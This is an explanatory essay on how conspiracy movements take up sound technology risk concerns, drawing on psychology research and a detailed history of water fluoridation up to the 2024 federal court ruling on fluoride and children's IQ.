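# When conspiracy movements take up legitimate concerns about technology: fluoridation, nuclear power, GMOs, 5G, the lab leak and AI

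## What does it mean for a conspiracy movement to absorb a risk concern?

Researchers can test the claim that high doses of fluoride may harm children's brains by measuring how much fluoride children take in and following how they develop. Someone who makes that claim may also say, sometimes in the same speech, that fluoride is a plot to pacify the public, which is a conspiracy theory. A listener who rejects the conspiracy theory may dismiss the toxicology too.

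Conspiracy theories have formed around fluoridated drinking water, nuclear power, genetically modified food, 5G mobile networks and the hypothesis that the Covid-19 virus escaped from a laboratory. In each dispute, some people were asking questions that did not depend on a conspiracy. Conspiracy theorists may also join the people who now warn about severe harms from artificial intelligence, so it is useful to know what happened to those earlier questions, the people who asked them and the laws they wanted.

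A *risk concern* is a claim that a technology may cause a specific harm, provided people can test the claim or at least debate it using evidence. Its *sound core* is the part that the evidence supports or that deserves inquiry.

### Theories, suspicion and distrust

Douglas and Sutton (2023), in *What Are Conspiracy Theories*, define a conspiracy theory as a belief that two or more people or groups have secretly worked together to bring something about, where the alleged plot is of public interest but not public knowledge. The public-interest condition excludes surprise birthday parties. The public-knowledge condition excludes the belief that al-Qaeda secretly planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the public generally accepts it, but not the belief that Mossad planned them. Douglas and Sutton admit that this second condition is fuzzy, because nobody can say how many people must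 accept a belief before it stops being a conspiracy theory.

The definition does not require the belief to be false. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* (Imhoff and Bertlich, 2024) gives the example of American activists in the 1960s who suspected that their government was infiltrating and undermining their movements. Files stolen from an FBI office proved them right. Other scholars do require the belief to be false. *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship* (Trauthig, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defines conspiracy theories as false claims about secret plots and calls the real plots conspiracies. That usage is closer to everyday speech, but Imhoff and Bertlich point out that one must then establish the truth before deciding what to call the belief, and in some disputes the truth is what people disagree about.

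Douglas and Sutton hold that conspiracy theories, as a class, are more prone to falsity than other beliefs. A secret plot leaves less evidence than work done openly, and it is more likely to be exposed the more people it involves and the longer it lasts. So a listener has some reason to doubt an alleged plot on first hearing of it, but that reason has no bearing on how toxic fluoride is.

Some people are more inclined than others to explain events of any kind by secret plots. Psychologists call this tendency *conspiracy mentality*. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* (Bruder, Haffke and colleagues, 2013) introduced a questionnaire to measure it, in which respondents rate from 0 to 10 how likely each of five statements is to be true. Those who took it in English gave an average of 8.0 to the statement that the public never hears about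 many very important events, and 3.9 to the statement that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. The respondents had volunteered for a survey about conspiracy theories, so the averages do not describe the general population, but they suggest that mild suspicion is common. Higher scores predicted belief in particular conspiracy theories. Imhoff and Bertlich add that in a very corrupt country a high score may partly reflect accurate observation.

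Experiments from Imhoff's laboratory help to explain how one person can hold both a reasonable suspicion and a wild one. The researchers invented several conspiracy theories and had a pilot group rate their plausibility. In a new sample, people who scored lower on a test of analytic thinking agreed more with the implausible theories, but scores were unrelated to agreement with the plausible ones. A second experiment, which supplied evidence for or against a conspiratorial explanation of the same event, found a similar pattern. Conspiracy mentality, however, was associated with belief in both kinds of theory, though somewhat more strongly with the implausible kind. A suspicious person may therefore come to a sound concern in the same way as an absurd one, so the absurd belief is poor evidence against the sound concern.

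A *low-trust community* is a group whose members distrust government, science, business or the press by default, whether or not they believe in plots. African Americans, for example, have historical grounds for distrusting medicine, among them the Tuskegee study, in which researchers went on observing untreated syphilis in Black men long after an antibiotic could have treated it. Birchall and Knight's *Conspiracy Theories in the Time of Covid-19*, a study of the pandemic in Britain and the United States, cites an American survey from May 2021 that separated people who distrusted the health system from people closer to a conspiracist view of Covid-19. The survey gave no clear sign that people of colour were especially prone to refuse vaccines for conspiratorial reasons. An observer who treats distrust and conspiracy belief as the same thing will mistake low-trust communities for conspiracy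 movements.

A *conspiracy movement* is an organised or loosely linked group of people that campaigns on conspiracy theories. Such a movement *absorbs* a risk concern when it takes up the concern and outsiders come to identify the concern with the movement. If a movement campaigns against government surveillance for years but judges and newspapers continue to discuss surveillance in their own terms, the movement has adopted the concern without absorbing it.

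### Four situations that look alike

Absorption begins when a conspiracy movement takes up a sound concern. Birchall and Knight argue that lockdowns and the fast introduction of a new class of vaccines were proper subjects for public debate during the pandemic, but that conspiracy theories made it too easy to dismiss justified challenges to government decisions as irrational. Their claim captures the central worry about absorption, though it rests on their judgement as cultural historians rather than on an experiment.

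Opponents can also **attach the conspiracy label to a sound concern** that no conspiracy movement has taken up, which looks much the same from outside. In their essay collection *What To Do About Conspiracy Theories*, the editors Drążkiewicz and Harambam describe the term as a political tool that people with power can use to exclude those without it. One contributor, the media scholar Eileen Culloty, gives the example of the Syrian civil war. Foreign reporters could not enter the country and relied heavily on footage from activists, so there was good reason to criticize the standards of reporting. Yet British newspapers frequently dismissed critics of the Western account as conspiracy theorists. Some of those critics later made claims that did not hold up, so the label was partly accurate.

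People can also dismiss a real risk by calling it a false alarm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 warnings about health or the environment that writers had called false alarms. They judged that about a third concerned real risks. One was acid rain. A federal assessment in 1996 found damage to sensitive spruce and fir forests at high elevations, although two books of the 1990s said acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests.

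In other cases, **people add false claims to a sound concern**. The story that Bill Gates planned to implant microchips through vaccines shows how quickly this can happen, though it began with a true fact more than a risk concern. Birchall and Knight trace it to research, funded by Gates's foundation, on storing vaccination records as an invisible mark under the skin. In March 2020 Gates predicted in an online discussion that people would one day carry digital health records. A Swedish website about implantable technology combined the prediction with the research and inferred a plan for an injectable chip. A Baptist pastor in Florida then recast the chip as the biblical mark of the beast, in a video that drew 1.6 million views, and Roger Stone, a former adviser to Donald Trump, brought the story into the newspapers. Meanwhile, Birchall and Knight observe, a better question went unaddressed: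 whether the world should rely on billionaires to pay for distributing vaccines.

Birchall and Knight say that conspiracy stories often contain a kernel of truth and often reflect legitimate concerns. Both remarks are fair, but they can easily lead people to call a false concern legitimate. A story can include a true fact even though its central claim is unfounded. The research on vaccination records was real, for example, but it didn't support the claim about microchips. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Later research found no such link, and anger at drug companies, even when justified, is not evidence for one. We can sympathize with people's reasons for distrusting an industry and still say that they are wrong about a particular product.

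The first step in telling these situations apart is to state the claimed harm without the plot. If nothing testable remains, or if what remains has failed its tests, the concern is false, however understandable the distrust behind it. With fluoride, a testable question about dose and brain development remains.

The next thing to check is the order of events. If scientists or residents raised the concern before the conspiracy theory appeared, the theory is an addition. If opponents called the concern a conspiracy theory before any conspiracy movement had campaigned on it, they were labelling it. If the movement campaigned on it first and outsiders then began to treat the concern as belonging to the movement, the movement has absorbed it. A single dispute can go through all three in turn, so a verdict on "the anti-fluoridation movement" as a whole is seldom useful.

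Another useful check is how people respond to unwelcome evidence. Culloty distinguishes making a conspiracy claim, which puts a suspicion forward for the public to consider, from conspiracy thinking, which affirms the conclusion whatever the evidence. After the chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, Russian authorities maintained that the evidence for it was fabricated. A month later, a United Nations report concluded that the weapons must have come from territory under the Syrian government's control. Russia's leaders then stopped questioning whether the attack had happened and began to question the report's independence, without changing their conclusion. People with a sound concern can also behave this way, so the check is a better test of how people reason than of whether their claims are sound.

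Who first raised an alarm is some evidence of whether it is true. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University studied 31 health warnings about technologies, including fluoridation and nuclear weapons testing. According to a review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of them valid and 13 not. Warnings that came out of normal research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more often than those from government officials or citizens' groups, while the amount of press coverage had no relation to the truth. Because Mazur's finding concerns where a warning originated, it gives no reason to discount one that conspiracy theorists later repeated.

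### Credibility, coalition and policy

Association with a conspiracy movement can affect whether experts and the public still find a risk concern credible, who belongs to the coalition that presses it, and what governments do. Each of the five cases allows a judgement on all three.

Credibility means at least two things here, because a toxicologist can read the studies but most citizens have to decide whom to believe. A claim can also differ in credibility from the person who makes it. Douglas and Sutton found little evidence that calling an account a conspiracy theory makes it less credible to an audience, but they also report that people who voice support for conspiracy theories risk stigma. A scientist might therefore keep quiet about a concern that the public was still willing to hear.

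A conspiracy movement that joins a campaign brings votes, money and publicity, but it can also damage the campaign's credibility and may persuade scientists to leave. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris argues that accepting conspiracy theories requires rejecting epistemic authority (the standing of experts and institutions as sources of knowledge), which leaves believers open to co-option by certain political programmes and shields those programmes from criticism. If he is right, a political party may later come to direct both the conspiracy movement and the campaigners who welcomed it as an ally.

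Legislators respond to elections, lawsuits, costs and accidents as well as to expert opinion, so policy can depart from what experts advise. Hansen and Tickner list the supposed health effects of fluoridated water among the alarms that had led to no regulation by the time they wrote, despite the outcry. They also note that a company may abandon a product for fear of liability even when no regulator has acted. Winning the scientific argument is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a campaign to get its way.

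### Why these five cases, and what they leave out

Each of the five disputes contains at least one risk concern that people could argue on evidence, and in each, conspiracy theories grew up around that concern. The disputes run from the early Cold War to the pandemic and involve quite different technologies. They also end differently, and opposition to nuclear power, for example, kept a respectable standing that opposition to fluoridation lost. Such contrasts make the comparison useful, because if every case had ended badly, nobody could tell whether the conspiracy theorists had anything to do with it.

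The five cases can't show how likely a concern is to lose its standing once a conspiracy movement adopts it, because they aren't a representative sample. These disputes are familiar partly because conspiracy theorists became conspicuous in them. Concerns that no conspiracy movement ever took up are missing, and so are concerns that everyone has forgotten. This could bias the picture in either direction. If absorption usually destroys a concern's standing, the worst-damaged concerns have been forgotten and the five cases understate the damage. They overstate it if absorption usually has little effect, since the forgotten cases would then be the uneventful ones. The five cases are more useful for tracing how the damage happened, where it did.

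The European Environment Agency ran into a similar difficulty. Its first collection of case studies, in 2001, consisted entirely of early warnings that governments had wrongly ignored, so a reader could have concluded that warnings are generally right. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner later examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four, but by a strict standard that required government action and high confidence that the risk was not real. Mazur's list did not require government action, and 13 of its 31 warnings proved mistaken, which makes false alarms look much more common. But that list was drawn from an earlier researcher's collection of public controversies, so it also omits warnings that never caused one.

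## Why do conspiracy movements take up technological risks?

Most technologies never attract a conspiracy movement. A technology seems more likely to attract one when people cannot see the hazard or opt out of it, when many of them already distrust the authorities, and when the authorities have given them reason to. The chance also seems higher if someone benefits from raising the alarm, or if experts leave the discussion to others. Researchers know a good deal about why individuals believe conspiracy theories but much less about why a movement picks one technology over another, so some of these explanations are better supported than others.

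### Hazards that people can neither see nor refuse

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and whether anyone could control them. Most of the ratings reduced to two dimensions. A hazard scores high on *dread* if people feel unable to control it, if it could kill many at once, or if the people who bear the risk get little of the benefit. It scores high on *unknown risk* if people cannot observe it, if it is new, or if the harm takes years to appear. Lay people's fears followed dread most closely, while experts' judgements followed the expected number of deaths. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it twentieth.

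Nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology scored high on both dread and unknown risk. Water fluoridation scored high on unknown risk but low on dread, so a hazard can attract a conspiracy movement even if people don't dread it much.

Slovic was not studying conspiracy theories, but his work helps explain them. People who cannot detect a substance must take somebody's word for how much of it they are getting, so their safety depends on whether officials are honest. If they had no say in the exposure, whoever decided on it is an obvious suspect. But many hazards fit this description. Water companies also add chlorine without asking each household, and chlorine has never provoked a movement as large as the one against fluoridation.

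### People who already suspect a cover-up

A movement that takes up a new technology does not have to persuade its audience from scratch. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Goertzel, 1994) reports a telephone survey that asked 348 residents of southwestern New Jersey about ten conspiracy theories. 94% thought one or more were definitely or probably true. People who accepted one theory tended to accept others, including some with no obvious connection to it. For example, belief that the FBI was involved in the murder of Martin Luther King had a correlation of 0.34 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) with belief that Ronald Reagan and George Bush had plotted with Iran to delay the release of American hostages. There were exceptions, such as belief that the Air Force was hiding evidence of flying saucers, which was almost unrelated to belief in a Japanese plot against the American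 economy.

Goertzel suggested that some people hold a *monological* belief system, in which each conspiracy theory serves as evidence for the others. Wood, Douglas and Sutton, in *Dead and Alive* (2012), tested this idea with incompatible theories, which could not support one another. Among 137 British students, those who found it more believable that Princess Diana had faked her own death also found it more believable that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her. In a second study, with 102 students, belief that Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid on his compound correlated with belief that he was still alive. A third belief, that the American government was hiding something about the raid, accounted for the correlation. On this view, distrust of the official account links the theories, and a new theory gains some plausibility simply by opposing that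 account.

The philosopher Kurtis Hagen disputed the result in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems* (2018), calling it unfounded to conclude that conspiracy theorists tend to believe contradictory theories. Van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, showed how the correlation could mislead. Someone who thinks that Diana died in a car accident will reject both the theory that she was murdered and the theory that she faked her death, and enough people like that produce a positive correlation even if nobody believes both theories. In four studies with 7,641 participants, the correlation came mostly from people who accepted the official accounts. Among those who rejected them, it was negative on average, although it was positive for some topics. For instance, Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely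 to believe that it had natural causes if they also believed that it did not exist.

Some people do hold contradictory beliefs, however. *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, a reanalysis of eight studies with 8,590 participants, found that a large minority of those high in conspiracism, about 40%, endorsed at least one theory that was logically incompatible with another.

Van Prooijen's criticism may also apply to Goertzel's original finding. In an article by the Association for Psychological Science, he warned that people who reject every theory on a list could inflate the correlations between unrelated theories too. The strongest correlations in Goertzel's survey were among three theories about the origin and spread of AIDS, each rejected by nearly three-quarters of respondents or more. Because those theories also share a subject, the survey cannot show how much of the correlation is an artefact.

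Even if general suspicion is real, it would not explain why a movement turns to a particular technology at a particular time. Imhoff, Bertlich and Frenken (2022) find measures of conspiracy mentality more stable, harder to shift and less mixed up with other ideological content than measures of belief in specific theories. A trait that changes so little cannot by itself explain a sudden campaign against phone masts. *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024) also accepts that influence may run both ways between general suspicion and specific beliefs, so somebody who starts by worrying about one mast could end up suspicious of government in general.

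### Institutions that have earned suspicion

Some of this suspicion comes from experience. In Goertzel's survey, 31% of Black respondents thought it at least probably true that the government had deliberately spread AIDS among Black Americans, compared with 10% of the whole sample. Goertzel connected this belief with knowledge of the Tuskegee syphilis study. The theory was false, but knowing about the study gave people a reason to take it seriously. Across the whole sample, people who believed conspiracy theories were also more likely to feel that life was getting worse for the average person and that officials did not care.

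Companies give people grounds for suspicion too. In 2006 American regulators approved Gardasil, the drug company Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted infection that causes cervical cancer. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) describes how Merck paid an interest group, Women in Government, to lobby state legislatures to require the vaccine for school enrolment. Merck also agreed to make large campaign contributions to the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who issued an order requiring it. Journalists uncovered the contributions and then the lobbying payments, and the Texas legislature repealed the order before anyone had received an injection.

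A Texan who suspected a hidden arrangement would therefore have been right, and had good reason to want evidence about the vaccine from someone not paid by Merck. Secrecy also gave people reason to distrust the nuclear industry, which grew out of a weapons programme. In such cases a movement can point to a real deception and ask its audience to assume there is another.

### Organisers who gain from a new issue

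Public concern about a technology can go unused until a politician campaigns on it. In the introduction to *Populism and Conspiracy Theory* (Butter, Hatzikidi and colleagues, 2025), Michael Butter observes that populist leaders around the world use conspiracist rhetoric far more often than other politicians, accusing elites of plotting against the people. Several studies have also found that supporters of populist parties, including Alternative for Germany and Australia's One Nation, are more likely than other voters to believe conspiracy theories. A disputed technology suits populist politicians because it usually involves a large company and a regulator they can accuse. Butter adds that researchers have hardly studied the relationship between populism and conspiracy theories systematically. A correlation between party and belief also cannot show whether politicians created the suspicion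 or it already existed.

One small piece of evidence favours the second possibility. The film *JFK*, which presented the Kennedy assassination as a conspiracy, had revived public interest in the subject shortly before Goertzel's survey. Respondents who had seen it were no more inclined to believe conspiracy theories than those who had not. This is only one film in one survey, but it fits the idea that suppliers mostly steer an existing suspicion towards a new subject. The story about Bill Gates and the microchip spread this way, through people who already had an audience. Figures for what media outlets and sellers of alternative remedies earn when they take up a new scare would be more direct evidence, but they are much harder to find.

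People who oppose a movement can also make it seem bigger than it is. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, complained that the media and advocacy groups routinely lamented falling vaccination in the United States, even though coverage for several childhood vaccines had been at or above 90% for more than a decade. Parents who hear that many others are refusing a vaccine may wonder what those parents know, so such claims could lead to more refusals.

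### When parents hear from partisans before doctors

If medical bodies and universities will not discuss a question, people who want to discuss it will turn to whoever is willing, and the public will come to associate the question with those willing speakers. This explanation, that experts' withdrawal leaves the question to others, is plausible, but few studies have tested it directly. The nearest evidence comes from Dan Kahan of Yale Law School, who compared two vaccines.

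Hepatitis B, like HPV, is a sexually transmitted infection that can cause cancer. In the 1990s the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against it, and states added the vaccine to their school requirements without political controversy. In 2006 the CDC recommended the HPV vaccine for girls of 11 and 12. Dozens of states considered laws to require it, and all but one rejected them. By 2013, according to Kahan, 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV vaccine course. Hepatitis B vaccination coverage stayed at about 90% while the legislatures debated the HPV vaccine.

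Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project explains the difference partly by how each vaccine reached the public. It considers the explanation many people would give, the sexual politics of vaccinating young girls, incomplete because hepatitis B is sexually transmitted too. Health boards with little exposure to politics had added the hepatitis B vaccine to their lists as a matter of routine, and parents learned about it from their paediatricians. Merck instead sought fast-track approval for its HPV vaccine, which at first limited its use to girls and women because only they faced cervical cancer. It then began lobbying legislatures. As a result, parents first heard of the HPV vaccine from partisan news outlets, as a compulsory injection for girls. Kahan thinks Merck was trying to secure the market before a rival vaccine arrived.

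*Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why* (Kahan and others, 2010) supports part of this account. It describes an experiment with 1,538 American adults that tested *cultural cognition*, people's tendency to fit their judgement of a risk to their social group's views. Kahan and Landrum report that balanced information drove people with opposing values further apart. But both sides gave great weight to public health experts, and the disagreement disappeared when they formed the same impression of what the experts thought. This makes it plausible that a quieter introduction of the vaccine through paediatricians would have gone better.

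The comparison cannot prove that it would have. The two vaccines differed in the sex of the recipients, the decade, the lobbying and the political reputation of the sponsors, and we cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. School requirements also account for part of the gap in coverage, because most states required the hepatitis B vaccine and hardly any required the HPV vaccine.

The HPV vaccine is an imperfect example of expert withdrawal, because doctors had not refused to talk about HPV and many experts had warned that the way the vaccine was introduced would cause controversy. Kahan says that nobody considered these warnings because neither the CDC nor the drug regulator had a procedure for considering them. His account also does not involve a conspiracy movement. But it shows that the first people to explain a technology can affect how everyone hears later explanations, and so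 why a movement might benefit from explaining it first.

Experts who do speak up can still make matters worse. Kahan cites research suggesting that emphatic assurances that a technology poses no danger can make it seem riskier. If so, an agency that breaks a long silence with a blanket denial may do little better than one that stays silent.

### Trust in science is not enough

The believers described so far have mostly been people who distrust institutions. O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, asked whether people who trust science can be misled as well. They ran four preregistered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) on Americans recruited online. In the first, 532 people read an article about the "Valza virus", a fictional virus that, according to the article, a government had created in a laboratory and covered up. One version cited scientists at prominent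 universities who said their studies proved this, while the other cited activists. Readers then rated how much they believed the article, from 1 to 5.

Readers with high trust in science rated their belief in the activists' version at 2.90 on average and in the scientists' version at 3.77. They were also more willing to share the article when it cited scientists. The references made little difference to readers with low trust, whose average was close to 3.9 either way. A second experiment, with a sample that resembled the national population, found a weaker form of the same pattern for belief and no clear pattern for sharing. Instead of the virus story, the third experiment used claims from real websites that genetically modified food causes tumours and that the company Monsanto had hidden this. The articles drew on an animal study that a journal later retracted. The references raised belief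 among high-trust readers from 2.98 to 3.59.

The paper concludes that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience, but its results support a more limited claim. High-trust readers believed the false claims less than low-trust readers did overall. Scientific references removed most of that advantage, raising high-trust readers' belief to roughly the level that low-trust readers reached without references. The researchers measured trust after people had read the article, so the article may have affected some of their answers about trust.

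In the fourth experiment, participants first listed three benefits of science, three interesting landscapes, or three occasions when people had needed to think for themselves instead of blindly trusting what they were told. They then all read an article about the supposed dangers of genetically modified food. Among the 382 people who passed an attention check, those who had listed occasions for independent thinking believed the article somewhat less than those who had listed landscapes (3.23 against 3.54). Listing the benefits of science made no significant difference.

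These results suggest why a technological risk can be more useful to a conspiracy movement than an event such as the death of Princess Diana. The scientific literature on the risk will usually include an alarming study, sound or not, that the movement can cite. The citation helps the movement reach people who would have dismissed the same claim from an activist. If a journal withdraws the paper, most readers have no easy way of finding out, however much they trust science.

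## How did fear of fluoridated water come to stand for crankery, and was any of it right?

On 25 January 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its drinking water. Dentists had noticed that people who grew up with a lot of natural fluoride in their water had mottled teeth but few cavities, and researchers hoped that about 1 milligram per litre (mg/L) would prevent decay without visible mottling. They planned to follow children in Grand Rapids for 15 years and compare them with children in nearby Muskegon, where the water contained very little fluoride. The US Public Health Service and the American Dental Association (ADA) both endorsed fluoridation in 1950, five years into the trial. A year later Muskegon began fluoridating too, which left the trial without its comparison city.

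### Doubts that came before the plot

Some of the first doubts came from dentists, whose profession later defended fluoridation. The American Dental Association's journal argued in an October 1944 editorial that the potential for harm outweighed the potential for good. In the 1950s George Waldbott, an allergist in Michigan, described patients whose symptoms he blamed on fluoridated water. Christian Scientists and civil libertarians objected to compulsory medication, and toxicology cannot settle that question of consent.

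The historian Catherine Carstairs argues in *Debating Water Fluoridation Before Dr. Strangelove* (2015) that health bodies set aside early worries about toxicity partly because evidence of safety and effectiveness was mounting, and partly because people with little standing in science, medicine or dentistry had taken over the opposition. If she is right, the critics' reputation was already affecting how experts treated the question in the early 1950s, before most of the public had heard of it.

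The communist version of the story spread in those same years. A 1955 leaflet from the Keep America Committee presented fluoridated water, the polio vaccine and mental health programmes as parts of one communist scheme. Another rumour, for which there is no good evidence, was that the Nazis had used fluoride to make prisoners docile. The theory of a communist plot was already circulating when the John Birch Society, an anti-communist organisation, was founded in 1958. The Society had local chapters and publications all over the country, and its campaign made it easy for outsiders to treat any objection to fluoride as a Birch Society objection.

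In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), an American general starts a nuclear war because he believes that fluoridation is a communist plot against "our precious bodily fluids". Sixty years later, even people who take the toxicology seriously seem to feel obliged to mention the film. Judge Edward Chen quoted the general in a footnote to *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2024), his ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that fluoridated water posed an unreasonable risk to children. A contributor to the blog of the American College of Environmental Lawyers (ACOEL) opened a largely respectful account of that ruling with the same general.

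### Were most opponents conspiracy believers?

Many towns put fluoridation to a vote. Stevens Point, Wisconsin, rejected it in 1950, and over the next two decades fluoridation lost more local referendums than it won. Belief in a communist plot could explain those defeats only if the belief was extremely common.

Social scientists of the time looked for other explanations. In 1961, William Gamson found that voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who opposed fluoridation felt more politically powerless than those who supported it. Harvey Sapolsky, writing in *Science* in 1968, thought confusion explained the opposition better than alienation did. Voters heard one doctor call fluoride safe and another call it poison, and had no way to decide between them. A confused voter can reasonably vote no, since that leaves the water as it was.

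The largest study, *The Politics of Community Conflict* (1969) by Robert Crain, Elihu Katz and Donald Rosenthal, compared how hundreds of American cities decided whether to fluoridate. Cities were much more likely to do so if the mayor openly supported it and if officials decided without a referendum. Once a public campaign began, opponents could usually raise enough doubt to win. The number of conspiracy believers in a city probably didn't depend on whether its council called a vote, so these results suggest that political procedure mattered more than paranoia.

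We can't tell from this evidence what proportion of opponents believed in the plot, because the surveys mostly measured powerlessness and distrust. Activists may also have differed from voters. Birch Society members were far more likely to write letters and attend meetings than residents who simply voted no, so journalists and dentists would have met an unrepresentative sample of the opposition. The general in the film was a fair caricature of some campaigners, but not of the ordinary opponent.

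### Pressure on scientists who dissented

A scientist who doubted fluoridation risked being taken for one of those campaigners. In 1962 the ADA's journal published a dossier on opponents that listed reputable scientists alongside the Ku Klux Klan. The Australian social scientist Brian Martin collected cases in *Scientific Knowledge in Controversy* (1991) of dissenting dentists and researchers who had publications refused, their professional standing threatened or their character attacked. He argued that the dental profession's power, as well as the evidence, had kept the scientific debate looking closed.

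One clear case came soon after his book. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed William Marcus, a senior toxicologist who had criticised another federal programme for playing down bone cancers in rats given fluoride. The Secretary of Labor later found that the dismissal was retaliation and ordered the EPA to take him back. The finding did not settle whether Marcus was right about cancer.

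Fluoridation's defenders replied that journals rejected the critics' work because it was poor, and that debating the critics in public would suggest a scientific split that did not exist. Their reply has some merit, since critics were not shut out of journals altogether. John Colquhoun, a former principal dental officer of Auckland, New Zealand, turned against fluoridation and published his reasons in an academic journal in 1997. Ernest Newbrun and Herschel Horowitz answered him in the same journal two years later, accusing him of using evidence selectively. But refusing to debate still leaves public discussion to the critics, even when the defenders are right on the science.

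The stigma may also have delayed research on fluoride and the brain. The most often cited case is that of Phyllis Mullenix, a toxicologist at the Forsyth Dental Center in Boston, who lost her post in 1994 after a journal had accepted her paper reporting that fluoride changed the behaviour of rats. Some of her rats drank water with 125 mg/L of fluoride, more than a hundred times the level in American tap water, although she argued that rats need much higher doses to reach the same concentration in the blood as people. In 2006 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government, called for more research on fluoride and the brain. The two birth-cohort studies that changed the debate, from Mexico and Canada, did not appear until 2017 and 2019. *JAMA Pediatrics* published the Canadian study with a note from its editor saying that the decision to publish had not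 been easy.

There are innocent explanations for most of this. A study that measures fluoride in pregnant women and then tests their children takes most of a decade, and the editor did publish the paper. Staff had essentially finished the federal review of the evidence by May 2022, and it came out only in August 2024, but the delays followed two critical reviews by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It is plausible that some researchers avoided the subject to protect their careers, but the evidence is a few individual stories and a suggestive timeline. Rejected grant applications, or a comparison with a similar chemical that nobody associated with cranks, would be much better evidence.

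### What the studies of IQ have found

Most of the early critics worried about bones, kidneys and teeth, so later findings about the brain do not vindicate them. They were partly right about teeth. In 2015 the federal government lowered its recommended fluoride level from 0.7–1.2 mg/L to 0.7 mg/L, largely because more children had dental fluorosis, the mottling that excess fluoride causes.

In August 2024, the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal body that assesses chemical hazards, published a review of 72 studies of fluoride and children's IQ. Of the 19 studies it rated high-quality, 18 found lower IQ where exposure was higher. Undark's *Court Tells EPA to Consider Fluoride Risk, to Dentists' Dismay* (2024) reports that the NTP concluded with "moderate confidence" that exposures above 1.5 mg/L are consistently associated with lower IQ.

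That is more than double the American level of 0.7 mg/L, about which the NTP reached no such conclusion. Its report called for more research into the lower exposures typical of American tap water, according to CBS News' *Federal court rules against EPA in lawsuit over fluoride in water*. After reviewing the drafts, the National Academies advised that the report "cannot be used to draw any conclusions regarding low fluoride exposure concentrations", as quoted in *Decision in EPA Case* by I Like My Teeth, a campaign that supports fluoridation.

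The finding above 1.5 mg/L still matters to some Americans. The NTP estimated that about 1.9 million people had community water with at least that much natural fluoride. The EPA doesn't require suppliers to remove it unless it exceeds the legal maximum of 4 mg/L. The best-supported part of the concern is therefore about natural fluoride, which has received far less attention than fluoridation.

NTP scientists then combined the studies statistically. *Fluoride Exposure and Children's IQ Scores* (Taylor, Eftim and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2025) estimated from 13 studies with individual measurements that IQ was 1.63 points lower for each additional 1 mg/L of fluoride in urine. For fluoride in drinking water, the association disappeared when the analysis included only groups below 1.5 mg/L. It remained for fluoride in urine, which also reflects tea, toothpaste and food.

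The dental researcher Steven Levy wrote a critical editorial in the same issue. He pointed out that 52 of the 74 studies had a high risk of bias and that none came from the United States. Many of the studies relied on single urine samples, which only roughly measure a person's fluoride intake over the years. In another accompanying editorial, other researchers took the opposite view and called for a reassessment of fluoride exposure.

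The evidence closest to American conditions comes from three cohorts that measured fluoride in pregnant women's urine, all of which Chen discussed. In Mexico, children's IQ was 2.5 points lower for each additional 0.5 mg/L. In Canada, boys' IQ was 4.49 points lower for each additional 1 mg/L, but the study found no such association in girls. (Chen gave the figure for boys as 3.66, which was the study's result for boys and girls together, for each extra milligram of fluoride consumed per day.) A Danish study of 837 mothers and children found no significant association. Chen gave it little weight because he accepted expert testimony that effects are harder to detect at low exposures, where exposure varies less from person to person. That reasoning is statistically sound, but by his own figures the Danish mothers averaged 0.58 mg/L and the Canadian mothers only 0.42. Detection depends on the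 spread of exposures rather than the average, so these figures don't refute his explanation, but they do weaken it.

Newer work has mostly favoured the defenders of fluoridation. In November 2025 the sociologist John Robert Warren and colleagues published a study of nearly 27,000 Americans who were in high school in 1980. Those who grew up with fluoridated water did slightly better on school tests than those who hadn't, and showed no sign of cognitive harm by about the age of 60. The researchers inferred exposure from where people had gone to school and did not measure how much fluoride they or their mothers had taken in. I Like My Teeth's *Appellate Court Rules in Favor of the EPA in Fluoride Matter* also cites a 2025 review in England and an American study of April 2026 that found no harm. A small effect on some children exposed before birth remains possible at 0.7 mg/L, but a large effect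 on whole populations now looks unlikely.

### The safety margin in the 2024 ruling

A federal judge found an unreasonable risk at 0.7 mg/L because he was answering a different question from the scientists. In 2016 the environmental group Food & Water Watch, the Fluoride Action Network and others petitioned the EPA to ban fluoridation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, and they sued when it refused. Under the Act a judge decides the matter afresh, without deferring to the agency, and the plaintiffs need only show that an unreasonable risk is more likely than not.

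They did not have to prove that fluoridated water was harming anyone. The EPA estimates the *hazard level*, the dose at which a chemical starts to cause harm, and divides it by the dose people actually receive to get the *margin of exposure*. Because some people are more sensitive than others, the EPA normally wants a margin of at least 10. If the margin is smaller, the chemical presents a risk, and the agency then considers whether that risk is unreasonable.

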